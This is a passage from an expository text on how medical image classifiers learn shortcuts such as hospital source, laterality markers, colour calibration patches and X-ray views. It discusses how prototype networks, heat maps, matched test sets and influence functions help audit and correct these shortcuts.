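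The researchers tested whether a network would use the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. They resampled the training data to vary the pneumonia rate at each of two hospitals while keeping the overall rate the same. When the two rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the network's score on the training hospitals rose, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease.

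### One source for the sick and another for the healthy

In early COVID-19 datasets, the source of an X-ray often predicted the diagnosis perfectly, whereas the hospital had been an imperfect guide to disease at Mount Sinai and NIH. Positive images were scarce, so many developers took them from one repository and their negative images from an older collection. Any systematic difference between the two sources then predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near "worst-case" confounding. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

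They built two datasets. Dataset I followed the usual approach. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 X-rays taken largely from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Its negative images came from ChestX-ray14, the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. Dataset II was meant to be cleaner. It combined 96,270 negative images from PadChest, a collection from one hospital in Valencia, with 1,596 positive images from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which covers several hospitals in the same region.

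DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard image network on each dataset and tested it on both.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The network trained on Dataset I lost 47% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5, and the one trained on Dataset II lost 60%. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected images from one region to offer fewer shortcuts. But DeGrave and colleagues' figures show an obvious difference between the two Valencian collections. The X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the positive images and only 4.7% of the negative ones.

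The researchers examined several other possible causes of the drop on new data. Simpler networks did no better, so the size of the model did not explain it. A network trained on a single label had the same trouble, which ruled out the number of diseases to predict. The meaning of the label might also have shifted, because people choose X-rays for publication when the disease is visible, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests. However, the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

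Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis* mentions evidence that several hospitals had deployed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

### Markers, edges and shoulders

The external test revealed a problem but not which features caused it, so DeGrave and colleagues looked for them with heat maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the signs of the disease are. They also often highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows and other annotations found only in GitHub-COVID. The edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart were important too. Radiologists don't routinely use these regions to assess COVID-19, and the researchers attributed their importance to differences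 in patient positioning and beam direction.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. The networks altered the lungs, as one would hope, but also added or removed markers and made borders lighter or darker. Because the networks were trained on the two groups of images without using the classifier, these edits show how the groups differ, but not which differences the classifier uses. The researchers therefore ran the generated images through their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The edits together were enough to change the prediction, but because the lungs had also changed, this test can't show whether the markers or borders contributed.

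To isolate the effect of the laterality markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. The marker swap lowered the positive image's score more than any random swap did, but the network still gave it a probability of about 99%, so the marker strongly affected the predictions for this pair but was not the only cue.

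Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds several hundredfold, but the probability stayed below 1%.

Some of these shortcuts also work on external data. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the beam also did well on the other dataset, so a COVID-19 classifier could exploit either one wherever it correlates with the disease. Part of the remaining 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance reflected the disease itself.

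### Two active prototypes

Bontempelli and colleagues reused this data and the code that prepared it. They trained a ProtoPNet, the part-prototype network of the bird experiments, on 7,390 negative images from ChestX-ray14 and 250 positive ones from GitHub-COVID. They tested it on 1,147 negative images from PadChest and 597 positive ones from BIMCV-COVID-19+. To make shortcuts easier to identify, they left out X-rays showing other diseases, so the network only had to distinguish COVID-19 from no disease.

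The network had two prototypes for each class, but only one in each pair responded to the images, so an auditor could inspect everything that influenced the predictions by looking at two prototypes. The researchers viewed each of these on the ten training images that activated it most. They worked without radiologists or outside participants and objected only to responses that were obviously wrong because they fell outside the outline of the body or on arms and elbows.

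These regions fit DeGrave and colleagues' earlier finding that positioning and image edges mattered, since whether an elbow appears in the picture depends on how the patient stands and how someone crops the image. In one of that study's positive X-rays, the heat map was strongest in the bottom corners, outside the lungs. The prototypes led to the same general suspicion, and a person could see it without medical training.

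The prototypes, however, showed far fewer possible shortcuts. The heat maps and generated images had pointed to markers, arrows, borders, the diaphragm, the heart and the shoulders, and two active prototypes cannot display all of these at once. Each prototype also matches a 32 × 32 pixel patch of the resized X-ray, which may contain several cues. The first version of Bontempelli and colleagues' paper gives text on lung scans as an example of a shortcut that becomes a prototype, but it cites DeGrave and colleagues, whose networks had no prototypes.

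The audit had four rounds, with a correction after each of the first three. Forbidding patches wasn't enough, because shortcuts were so common that the network had trouble learning anything better. In the later rounds, the researchers also marked good patches for the prototypes to respond to, including patches to which a prototype did not yet respond. By the fourth round they found no more obvious shortcuts, and the F1 score on the external images had risen from 0.26 to 0.54.

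### What an F1 of 0.54 leaves unexplained

The F1 score doubled but remained low. The paper does not specify whether the score is for the positive class or averaged over both classes, which affects how to interpret it. We can use the class proportions in the test set to calculate what some trivial rules would score.

| Rule | F1 for the positive class | Average F1 over both classes |
|---|---|---|
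| Always answer "COVID-19" | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Always answer "no disease" | 0 | 0.40 |
| Toss a coin | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The 0.54 is more likely an average over the two classes than the score for the positive class. Bontempelli and colleagues report that the uncorrected network predicted COVID-19 too often, and its score of 0.26 is the average that always predicting COVID-19 would give. On this reading, the corrections improved the network from no better than always predicting COVID-19 to slightly better than random guessing. If 0.54 is instead the score for the positive class, the corrected network barely beats always predicting COVID-19.

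The network predicted COVID-19 too often, which is odd because only 3% of its training images were positive. It may have learned to recognise images from ChestX-ray14 and classified anything unfamiliar as COVID-19. Such a network would classify nearly all the test images as positive, since none came from ChestX-ray14. The published results don't test this explanation, but an auditor could do so by running the network on healthy X-rays from several other hospitals.

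The improvement also doesn't show how much the network learned about the disease, because in the test set, as in the training set, all the positive images come from one collection and all the negative images from another. A corrected network could improve by detecting lung changes or by using a difference in positioning that happens to hold in both datasets. In the second case, its prototypes might still lie on the body and pass inspection. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that a medical expert could give more detailed feedback about which parts of the lungs are relevant.

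Much of the improvement came from the patches marked as worth keeping. When the researchers repeated the last two rounds without the remembering loss, the final score was 0.40 instead of 0.54, a difference equal to half of the total gain. To repair the network, someone had to identify what it should use as well as find the shortcut among the exemplars.

### Which tool came first

The external test first revealed the problem, heat maps and generated images then suggested cues, and intervention tests confirmed some of them. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* follows the same order, describing the drop in performance on new datasets before the attempt to pinpoint shortcuts. The prototypes came last and added a way to correct the network, because a person could forbid a patch and retrain, which a heat map alone doesn't allow.

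Bontempelli and colleagues knew from the start that the data contained shortcuts, so their audit is closer to confirmation than to discovery. Without that knowledge, exemplars would have had some chance of revealing the shortcuts in Dataset I. A row of COVID-19 images with arrows drawn on them looks like a set of journal figures, and a match to an elbow is suspicious when the task is to diagnose a lung disease.

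Subtler differences would be harder to notice. As with the tagged X-rays in the worked example, disease and source coincide in every exemplar, whether or not the network relies on the source.

External images break this link. A healthy X-ray from Valencia that the network labels as COVID-19 serves the same purpose as the healthy image with a tag. Exemplars are worth reading for such mistakes, so an auditor who has external images should run them through the network first and then look at the exemplars for the images it misclassifies.

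### Shortcuts inside the lungs

Later work suggests that the source problem extends beyond markers and elbows. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software and affect the whole image. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups and changed the sharpness of one. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only about sharpness, since there was no disease to detect. They trained another network on contrast in the same way.

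These networks were then tested on COVID-19 datasets, although neither had been trained on COVID-19 labels. On COVIDx, a pooled public dataset from the makers of COVID-Net, the sharpness network separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network reached 0.81. On three collections curated by medical professionals, both scored close to 0.5, which is chance level.

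Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on two datasets of similar size. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other collections. The other was trained on positive and negative patients seen at the same hospitals over the same months. Its AUC was 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere, so an auditor should probably have been more worried by the first classifier's perfect score.

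A prototype that matched the sharpness of the lungs would pass inspection, like one that matched a leg band on a bird.

The older collections that supply negative images are just as recognisable. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network trained to identify which of four public collections, including ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, an X-ray came from. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, compared with 25% for guessing. If a developer pools these collections and a disease is more common in one than another, a classifier could therefore use the source to predict the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a tool that looks for problems before training by computing statistics for a whole dataset and selecting a subset of images for a person to review.

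Developers still test on pooled data. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) penalises a network during training when its heat map is stronger outside the lungs than inside, or when it depends much more on one of shape, texture and brightness than on the others. The method raised a standard network's F1 score from 0.899 to 0.931 on a COVID-19 database that combines images from many hospitals. The training and test images came from the same database, so a shortcut based on each image's source could improve results on both.

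Batchuluun and colleagues may have added another shortcut when they balanced the classes. They brought every class to 5,000 images by discarding some from the larger classes and adding rotated, flipped, blurred or brightened copies to the smaller ones. By their counts, about 28% of the COVID-19 images and 73% of the viral pneumonia images were altered copies, but none of the normal X-rays were. Blur and unusual brightness would then correlate with disease. As they describe the procedure, they also split the data after making the copies, so an X-ray and its altered copy could end up in different subsets.

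## Skin lesions and hip fractures: confirming a known shortcut and discovering an unknown one

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, audited a network trained on photographs of skin lesions. They knew of a shortcut in advance, as Bontempelli and colleagues did with their chest X-rays. They also inspected a network trained on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital and found a probable shortcut that they hadn't been looking for. Both networks were of the same kind, so the two audits allow a fairly direct comparison of confirming a known shortcut and discovering an unknown one.

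### How PIP-Net adds up evidence

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, introduces a part-prototype network of the same name, designed to fix a problem with ProtoPNet and its relatives. ProtoPNet's training rewards the network for matching images of the same class to a shared prototype, whether or not the matching patches look alike. Suppose a class consists of all pictures that contain either a sun or a dog. A network with few prototypes may learn one prototype that matches both, and a person who looks at its patches will have trouble telling what it represents.

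PIP-Net classifies an image in four steps:

1. **Backbone.** As in ProtoPNet, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid. In the medical study it had 13 × 13 cells, with 768 numbers for each.
2. **Assignment.** A function called softmax converts the numbers in each cell into probabilities that add up to 1. Each of the 768 positions is one prototype, and its value is the probability that the cell shows that prototype.
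3. **Max-pooling.** Again as in ProtoPNet, only the highest value for each prototype counts. Here it is a presence score between 0 and 1.
4. **Scoring sheet.** The network multiplies each presence score by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

The weights can't be negative, so a prototype can count for a class but not against it. Most weights end up at exactly zero, so an auditor only needs to read the prototypes with nonzero weights. Unlike ProtoPNet, PIP-Net has no fixed number of prototypes per class, no stored prototype vectors and no projection step. To see what a prototype represents, a person looks at the training patches with the highest presence scores for it, so PIP-Net's exemplars are top-activating images cropped to patches.

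The prototypes form before the network sees any labels. In this pretraining stage, the program makes two altered copies of each training image, for example by changing its colours, and rewards the network for assigning matching cells to the same prototype. If **z**′ and **z**″ are the probabilities for the same cell in the two copies, the alignment loss is

alignment loss = −average over cells of log(**z**′ · **z**″)

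The loss is 0 if both copies put all their probability on the same prototype. If both divide it evenly between the same two prototypes, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, so training favours clear assignments. The network could also reach a loss of 0 by assigning every cell of every image to one prototype. A second loss prevents this by adding up each prototype's presence scores over a small batch of images and taking −log(tanh(sum)), averaged over the prototypes. The penalty is very large for a prototype that never appears in the batch, but falls to 0.27 for a total of 1 and 0.005 for a total of 3, so a prototype can represent either a common pattern or a fairly rare one.

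The second stage uses the labels to train the weights and adjust the prototypes, while keeping both pretraining losses. During this stage, the network replaces each class score *s* with log(*s*² + 1), which shrinks large scores and so encourages training to reduce weights that contribute nothing. A score of zero stays zero, so an image with no relevant prototype gets a score near zero for every class, and the network abstains. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues tested this with a network trained on cats and dogs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the pet photographs, it accepted 12.9% of bird photographs but only 0.9% of car photographs.

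They also measured how often a prototype's ten best patches showed the same part of a bird. The average was 92% for PIP-Net and 44% for ProtoPNet. Some of the difference came from a newer backbone, since PIP-Net scored 63% with the same type of backbone as ProtoPNet. This consistency helps an auditor, because a cue is easier to recognise when its prototype doesn't also represent something harmless.

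### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The skin photographs come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Many contain an elliptical coloured patch used to calibrate colours. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 46% of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. In these images, a patch therefore always indicates a benign lesion, even though it has nothing to do with the skin.

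The researchers measured the effect on a standard image network without using any exemplars. They pasted patches from benign images into malignant ones, excluding any image in which the patch covered part of the lesion. The network recognised 88.6% of the remaining 361 malignant images before the patches were added and 19.1% afterwards. Because the patches might have hidden useful skin, the researchers also filled the same area with artificial skin. This barely changed the predictions, so the patch itself was responsible for the drop.

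The reverse test had a smaller effect. When Nauta, Walsh and colleagues painted over the patches in benign images, the share that the network classified correctly fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. This was still far above the 53.7% it achieved on benign images that had never contained a patch. They suggest that patches may occur more often next to lesions that are easy to recognise as benign.

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues then trained a PIP-Net on the ISIC images and looked for the patches among its prototypes. Other researchers had already published masks marking the patches, so a program could do the search. It counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped with a mask, and 43 prototypes did. The paper gives the total number of relevant prototypes as 119 in a table and 113 in its text. It also reports that 75 remained after the researchers switched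 off the patch-related ones, which fits neither total exactly.

This confirmed a shortcut that was already known, since the masks existed only because somebody had identified the cue. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues say a person could have picked out the prototypes by hand. This seems realistic, since each patch is a bright, flat colour next to skin, but they didn't test it.

To check that the network used these prototypes, the researchers ran it on the 361 malignant images with pasted patches. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. The network's ability to abstain did not prevent these errors, because the patch was a familiar pattern with a large weight. In one published example, a malignant image with a pasted patch scored 271.7 for benign and 48.1 for malignant.

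In the paper, "specificity" means accuracy on malignant images and "sensitivity" means accuracy on benign images, the reverse of the usual medical convention and of the 2021 study. This affects the conclusion that PIP-Net, with a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 67.0%, is comparable to the earlier network, with 90% and 75%. The earlier network recognised 90% of the malignant lesions and PIP-Net recognised 67%, so PIP-Net missed about three times as large a share of the cancers. PIP-Net also raised far fewer false alarms, and the average accuracy over the two classes is about 82% for both networks. Part of the difference may come from the earlier network's decision threshold, which Nauta, Walsh and colleagues had set low to catch more cancers.

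### Switching prototypes off

The two studies also tried different repairs. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues replaced the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained the network. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues changed PIP-Net only by setting the weights of its 43 patch-related prototypes to zero. Both studies used the same 361 malignant images.

| Network | Malignant images recognised, unaltered | Malignant images recognised, patch pasted in |
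|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.6% | 19.1% |
| Standard network, retrained without patches | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| PIP-Net | 67.0% | 9.1% |
| PIP-Net, patch-related prototypes off | 69.3% | 65.7% |

The retrained network still lost more than a third of its correct answers when a patch was pasted into the images. Its training images had contained no patches, and Nauta, Walsh and colleagues suspect that it responded unpredictably to an unfamiliar object. The repaired PIP-Net still detects the patch, but this no longer adds to the score. In the example above, the score for benign fell from 271.7 to 0.2 while the score for malignant stayed at 48.1. The networks differ in too many ways to conclude from the table that switching off prototypes is the better method, but the comparison within each row is sound.

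Even in the last row, the patch still causes a drop of 3.6 percentage points, or about 13 images. The masks sometimes left out the edge of a patch, so the program may have missed a few prototypes. A patch can also affect the scores of neighbouring cells.

The repair also changed predictions for images without patches. Accuracy on unaltered malignant images rose slightly, and accuracy on benign images without a patch fell from 95.6% to 93.8%. Some of the 43 prototypes must therefore also have responded to things other than patches. The selection rule allowed this, because up to 80% of a prototype's appearances could be outside the patches.

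After the repair, the network still classified 99.9% of benign images with patches correctly, although the average number of relevant prototypes it found in each image fell from 13.6 to 2.6. Those few were enough, probably because half of the benign training images had no patch, so the network had to use other evidence to classify them.

Switching off a prototype involves no further training, so the model cannot learn a new shortcut to replace it, unlike in the bird experiments, where the chain replaced the branches. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer afterwards to improve accuracy, but that would bring back some of the risk, since the weights could shift to another misleading prototype.

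### An X-ray view for patients who cannot move

The hip X-rays were taken between 2005 and 2018 at Ziekenhuisgroep Twente, a Dutch hospital group. PIP-Net learned to detect fractures in them with 94.0% accuracy, which gave no reason for suspicion. When Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues looked through the prototypes, they noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards a fracture appeared only in one X-ray view. The hospital uses this view in the emergency room for patients who cannot move, not for standard outpatient examinations. Immobile patients are much more likely to have a broken hip, so the view predicts the diagnosis.

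Anyone might have noticed that the patches came from similar pictures, some showing the edge of a bed, but only someone who knew when the hospital takes that view and what it implies about the patient would have found this suspicious. Checking whether a patch lies in the right place was enough for the birds and the COVID-19 X-rays, but it would not raise doubt about a patch on the patient's hip. A trauma surgeon at the hospital helped Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues compare the prototypes with medical knowledge.

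The researchers switched off all prototypes related to this view. PIP-Net then gave roughly half of the images taken from that view a score of zero. In one example, the score for a fracture fell from 121.0 to 0. They conclude that the network had based some of its decisions on the view alone.

The zeros show that the network had no other evidence for a fracture in these images, but they don't show what the 20 prototypes had detected. A fracture looks different from different angles, so a prototype that appears in only one view could still represent a real fracture. In the same paper's ankle X-rays, one prototype finds a joint only in front views and another finds the same joint only in side views, and the researchers consider both medically sensible. If some of the 20 hip prototypes likewise detected real fractures from one angle, switching them off removed real evidence, and the score would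 still have fallen to zero.

An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by testing the network on images of patients who had the emergency view but no fracture. If the network classifies most of them as fractures, it relies on the view. If it classifies them correctly, the prototypes probably respond to the fracture. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues report neither such a test nor the network's accuracy after the repair, so the evidence for this shortcut is weaker than the evidence for the coloured patches.

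Some other hip prototypes are also ambiguous. The one with the largest weight consistently lies where the head of the thigh bone meets the socket, although the fracture is often slightly lower. White lines in its patches may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which are associated with age and therefore with fractures. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues consider this a plausible indicator. Another important prototype lies on the fracture in some images and below it in others, and they do not determine whether it contains evidence of a fracture or is a shortcut.

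### Matching patients by what the hospital recorded

Four years earlier, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues at Mount Sinai had reached a similar suspicion about hip fractures without using prototypes. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), they collected 23,602 hip X-rays along with records about the patients and their care. A classifier that used only the images detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, while a model that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, reached 0.89. A network could also predict many of these variables from the images. It identified the scanner model perfectly and predicted, with an AUC of 0.79, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

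To test whether the fracture classifier relied on such information, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set instead of the images. They paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one without a fracture from as similar a patient as possible. The more variables they matched, the less recognising those variables could help the classifier.

| How Badgeley and colleagues chose the images without fractures | AUC |
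|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched by all of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is no better than guessing, so the classifier had detected almost nothing about the fracture itself. Matching by age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

The design of the classifier probably made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels and summarised each with ten numbers before training the final classifier. These steps would probably have lost the detail needed to detect a fine crack in the bone. Eight of the ten numbers depended more on the scanner model than on any other recorded variable. The training set also contained only 572 fractures.

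They repeated the test on a classifier that Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random test set and a matched one. This classifier located the hip joint before examining it at high resolution. It also had about twice as many training images, with a higher share of fractures. Fewer variables were available for matching, so the test could have missed some reliance on shortcuts. Still, the result counts against Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues' view that any deep learning method would probably use the link between immobility and fractures as a shortcut.

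Matching shows how much of a classifier's performance depends on a set of recorded variables, but not which part of the image reveals them. The Dutch researchers' prototypes revealed a specific view without measuring how much of the 94.0% accuracy depended on it. Matching the patients by view would have measured this, but someone would first have had to suspect the view or at least record it, and it was the prototypes that drew attention to it.

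### A shortcut or fair context?

It isn't obvious that a network should ignore a patient's context, since doctors use it too. A radiologist who knows that a patient fell and can't stand will look harder for a fracture, and Badgeley and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians interpret images better when they know the patient's situation.

Badgeley and colleagues think the answer depends on how people use the network. If it works on its own, they argue, such variables can improve its predictions, and it doesn't matter whether anyone knows it uses them. If it gives a radiologist a second opinion, the radiologist may count the same fact twice. Suppose she already suspects a fracture because the patient can't move. A high score from the network would seem to confirm her suspicion, but it adds no new information if it comes from the view.

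A simple simulation estimated how much double counting reduces predictive performance. A model that combined the image classifier's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the images and variables together. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the simulation did not involve doctors.

The claim about networks that work on their own is harder to accept. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network gained an advantage from recognising hospitals and lost it in Indiana. A fracture detector that relies on the emergency view would have the same problem in a hospital that takes this view of everyone, or of nobody. Its operators need to know about this dependence to anticipate the failure.

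The view also can't help with the most important decision, which is whether an immobile patient has a fracture. All immobile patients are imaged this way, so the view only helps separate emergency patients from outpatients. An outpatient with a fracture would lack the cue. It therefore seems right to treat the view as a shortcut in a network that is supposed to detect fractures in images, though a program that decides which X-rays a radiologist should read first could legitimately use the same information.

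*Ensuring medical AI safety* makes a similar distinction between artefacts that are irrelevant to medicine, such as device watermarks, and those that have a medical meaning but don't affect the outcome, such as a dermatologist's marks on the skin. The coloured patches are the first kind, and the hip view is closer to the second. *Exploring Prototype Networks for Surgical Vision* also warns against treating every prototype that captures context as a failure, because it may reveal a meaningful association, such as one between an instrument and the tissue surgeons use it on.

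*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a case much like the hip view. The researchers asked a model that handles text and images to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the most important concepts was "wiring", and the X-rays that activated it most strongly showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut, because the wires show that a doctor suspected illness, not that the patient's anatomy is abnormal.

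The same kind of cue is valid in MURA, a public collection of bone X-rays that Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues also used. MURA labels an image abnormal if it shows metal hardware, even without a fracture. Most of PIP-Net's important prototypes for "abnormal" were plates, screws and artificial joints, which match this definition but would be shortcuts in a fracture detector.

### Text, plaster casts and wrong labels

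The prototypes also exposed mistakes in the data. Because pretraining uses no labels, it creates prototypes for any recurring pattern, including markers, tags and background that the finished network ignores. One pretrained prototype for the hip X-rays matched text in the upper right corner of a few images. Such text could identify a patient, so Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues propose using prototypes to check that a hospital has anonymised its images.

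Prototypes from this stage describe the data, not the classifier, so an auditor has to check the weights to see whether the network uses them. In MURA, a prototype of rotated text did have a weight and counted towards "normal". *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that another network, trained to recognise frontal chest X-rays, became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the images. Networks trained without text did not have this problem.

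In the ankle X-rays, a prototype that counted towards a fracture matched plaster casts and splints. Patients in casts have usually been diagnosed already, and the researchers had meant to exclude images from follow-up visits, but the prototype showed that some were still included. The researchers recommend removing the images in which the prototype appears so that casts don't become a shortcut. The network had probably started to use casts and splints already, since the prototype had a weight. The prototype also responded to soft tissue in a few images, so someone would have to check the images before deleting them.

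One of the best matches for a prototype of metal hardware in the hand was a MURA image wrongly labelled normal, since the metal in it should have made it abnormal. This is an efficient way to find labelling errors because the auditor only has to look for images whose label disagrees with the prototype's class. However, it finds only errors that conflict with a pattern the network has learned. If most images with a certain kind of hardware had the wrong label, the network would learn the wrong rule, and the wrong labels would agree with the prototype's class.

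### What later studies check

Few researchers have repeated this kind of audit in medicine. In their 2026 survey, Le and colleagues distinguish several questions about a prototype: whether removing the highlighted region from the image lowers the prototype's score, whether removing the prototype changes the prediction, whether experts find it clinically meaningful, and whether doctors make better decisions with it. They credit Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues with testing the second. None of the core studies in the survey tests both the first and the second, so none has checked every step from the pixels to the prediction.

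The highlighted region can be misleading in PIP-Net as well. *PiPViT* (2025) compared several prototype networks on retinal scans containing drusen, small deposits under the retina. PIP-Net classified the scans well, but its prototypes marked only the most typical parts of the deposits. An auditor who sees such a patch may recognise what it shows but underestimate how much of the image matters.

More often, researchers ask doctors to judge the prototypes. For *PIPNet3D* (2024), which applies PIP-Net to brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, two radiologists rated 35 prototypes, and the researchers counted those with an average rating of at least 3.5 as coherent. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, radiologists looked at 22 breast lesions alongside the five most active prototypes for each and rated their trust in the classification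 from 1 to 5. For *CaliDent-Net*, a classifier of dental X-rays, one of the authors judged 38 of 40 retrieved prototypes to be consistent with the predicted diagnosis. The paper advises caution because this author was neither independent nor blinded.

Any of these ratings could miss a shortcut. The coloured patches, for example, make very coherent prototypes. A retrieved X-ray can have the right diagnosis but resemble the test image only because both come from the same scanner. To expose a shortcut, the reviewers would have to look for cues that correlate with the diagnosis for the wrong reason, as Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues did when they asked when the hospital takes a certain X-ray view.

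Le and colleagues found only one study that measured whether prototype explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images using an adapted ProtoPNet. Seeing the model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Also seeing the prototypes did not reduce it significantly further, although it made the clinicians more confident, and some of them did worse. The task did not involve looking for shortcuts, but the result is a reason not to treat confidence in an explanation as evidence that the model is sound.

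Some newer designs try to separate shortcuts from medical evidence during training. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) describes a skin-lesion classifier with two libraries of prototypes, one for signs of disease and one for artefacts. The classifier computes the diagnosis only from distances to the disease prototypes, each of which corresponds to a real training image. If the network sorts the cues correctly, nobody would need to switch off prototypes by hand. A ruler or a coloured patch in the wrong library is easy to recognise, but recognising a cue like the hip view would again require someone who knows how the hospital takes its pictures.

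## Hospital tags, stripes and blur: a blinded test of whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues found the hip view by reading prototypes, but nobody knows whether they overlooked other shortcuts in the same X-rays. When researchers plant a shortcut themselves, they know what an audit should find, and they can keep the shortcut secret from the people doing the audit. Adebayo and colleagues, whose imaginary engineer had to judge a knee classifier without knowing about its hospital tag, ran this kind of test with heat maps, concept scores and influence rankings. The influence rankings were the only exemplars they tested, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing how such a ranking works.

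### What an influence function estimates

To avoid retraining a model without each training example in turn, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a formula from statistics. They imagine giving one training example *z* slightly more weight and calculate how fast the loss *L* on a test example *t* changes in response:

influence(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

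The expression is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) has one number per parameter, which describes how the loss on the training example changes as that parameter changes. Together, these numbers give the direction in which the example pulls the model. The Hessian *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of *H* converts the pull into a movement of the parameters, which is large in directions where moving them raises the loss on the other training examples only a little. The gradient ∇*L*(*t*) then converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test example.

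Deleting an example changes its weight by −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, so the predicted change in the test loss is −influence/*n*. For a model with one parameter, gradients of 3 and 2, a curvature of 4 and 100 training examples, the influence is −2 × ¼ × 3 = −1.5, so deleting the example would raise the test loss by 0.015. If the curvature were only 0.5, the rest of the data would constrain the parameter less, and the loss would rise by 0.12.

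The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, meets these conditions with the usual penalty on large parameters. When Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining.

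For logistic regression, the formula also shows how an influence ranking differs from a list of nearest neighbours. Both use the similarity between the training and test inputs, but influence multiplies it by the probability that the model gives to the training example's wrong label. This factor is 0.01 if the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, and 0.9 if it gives it only 10%, so at equal similarity the badly fitted example counts 90 times as much. A training example with the same label as the test input can also do harm. Koh and Liang show a handwritten 7 that lowered the model's confidence that another 7 was a 7, because the model treated the two images as very different.

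Both properties matter for shortcuts. A model that relies on a tag is usually confident about its tagged training images, so each gets a small factor. And if a thousand training images carry the tag, deleting one leaves the shortcut in place. The estimated influence of any single tagged image may therefore be tiny, and an auditor depends on tagged images still ranking above the others.

### Where the estimate goes wrong in deep networks

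Deep networks violate the assumptions because their loss has many low points and training usually stops before reaching any of them. For a large network, *H* is also too big to compute and invert, so programs approximate its effect.

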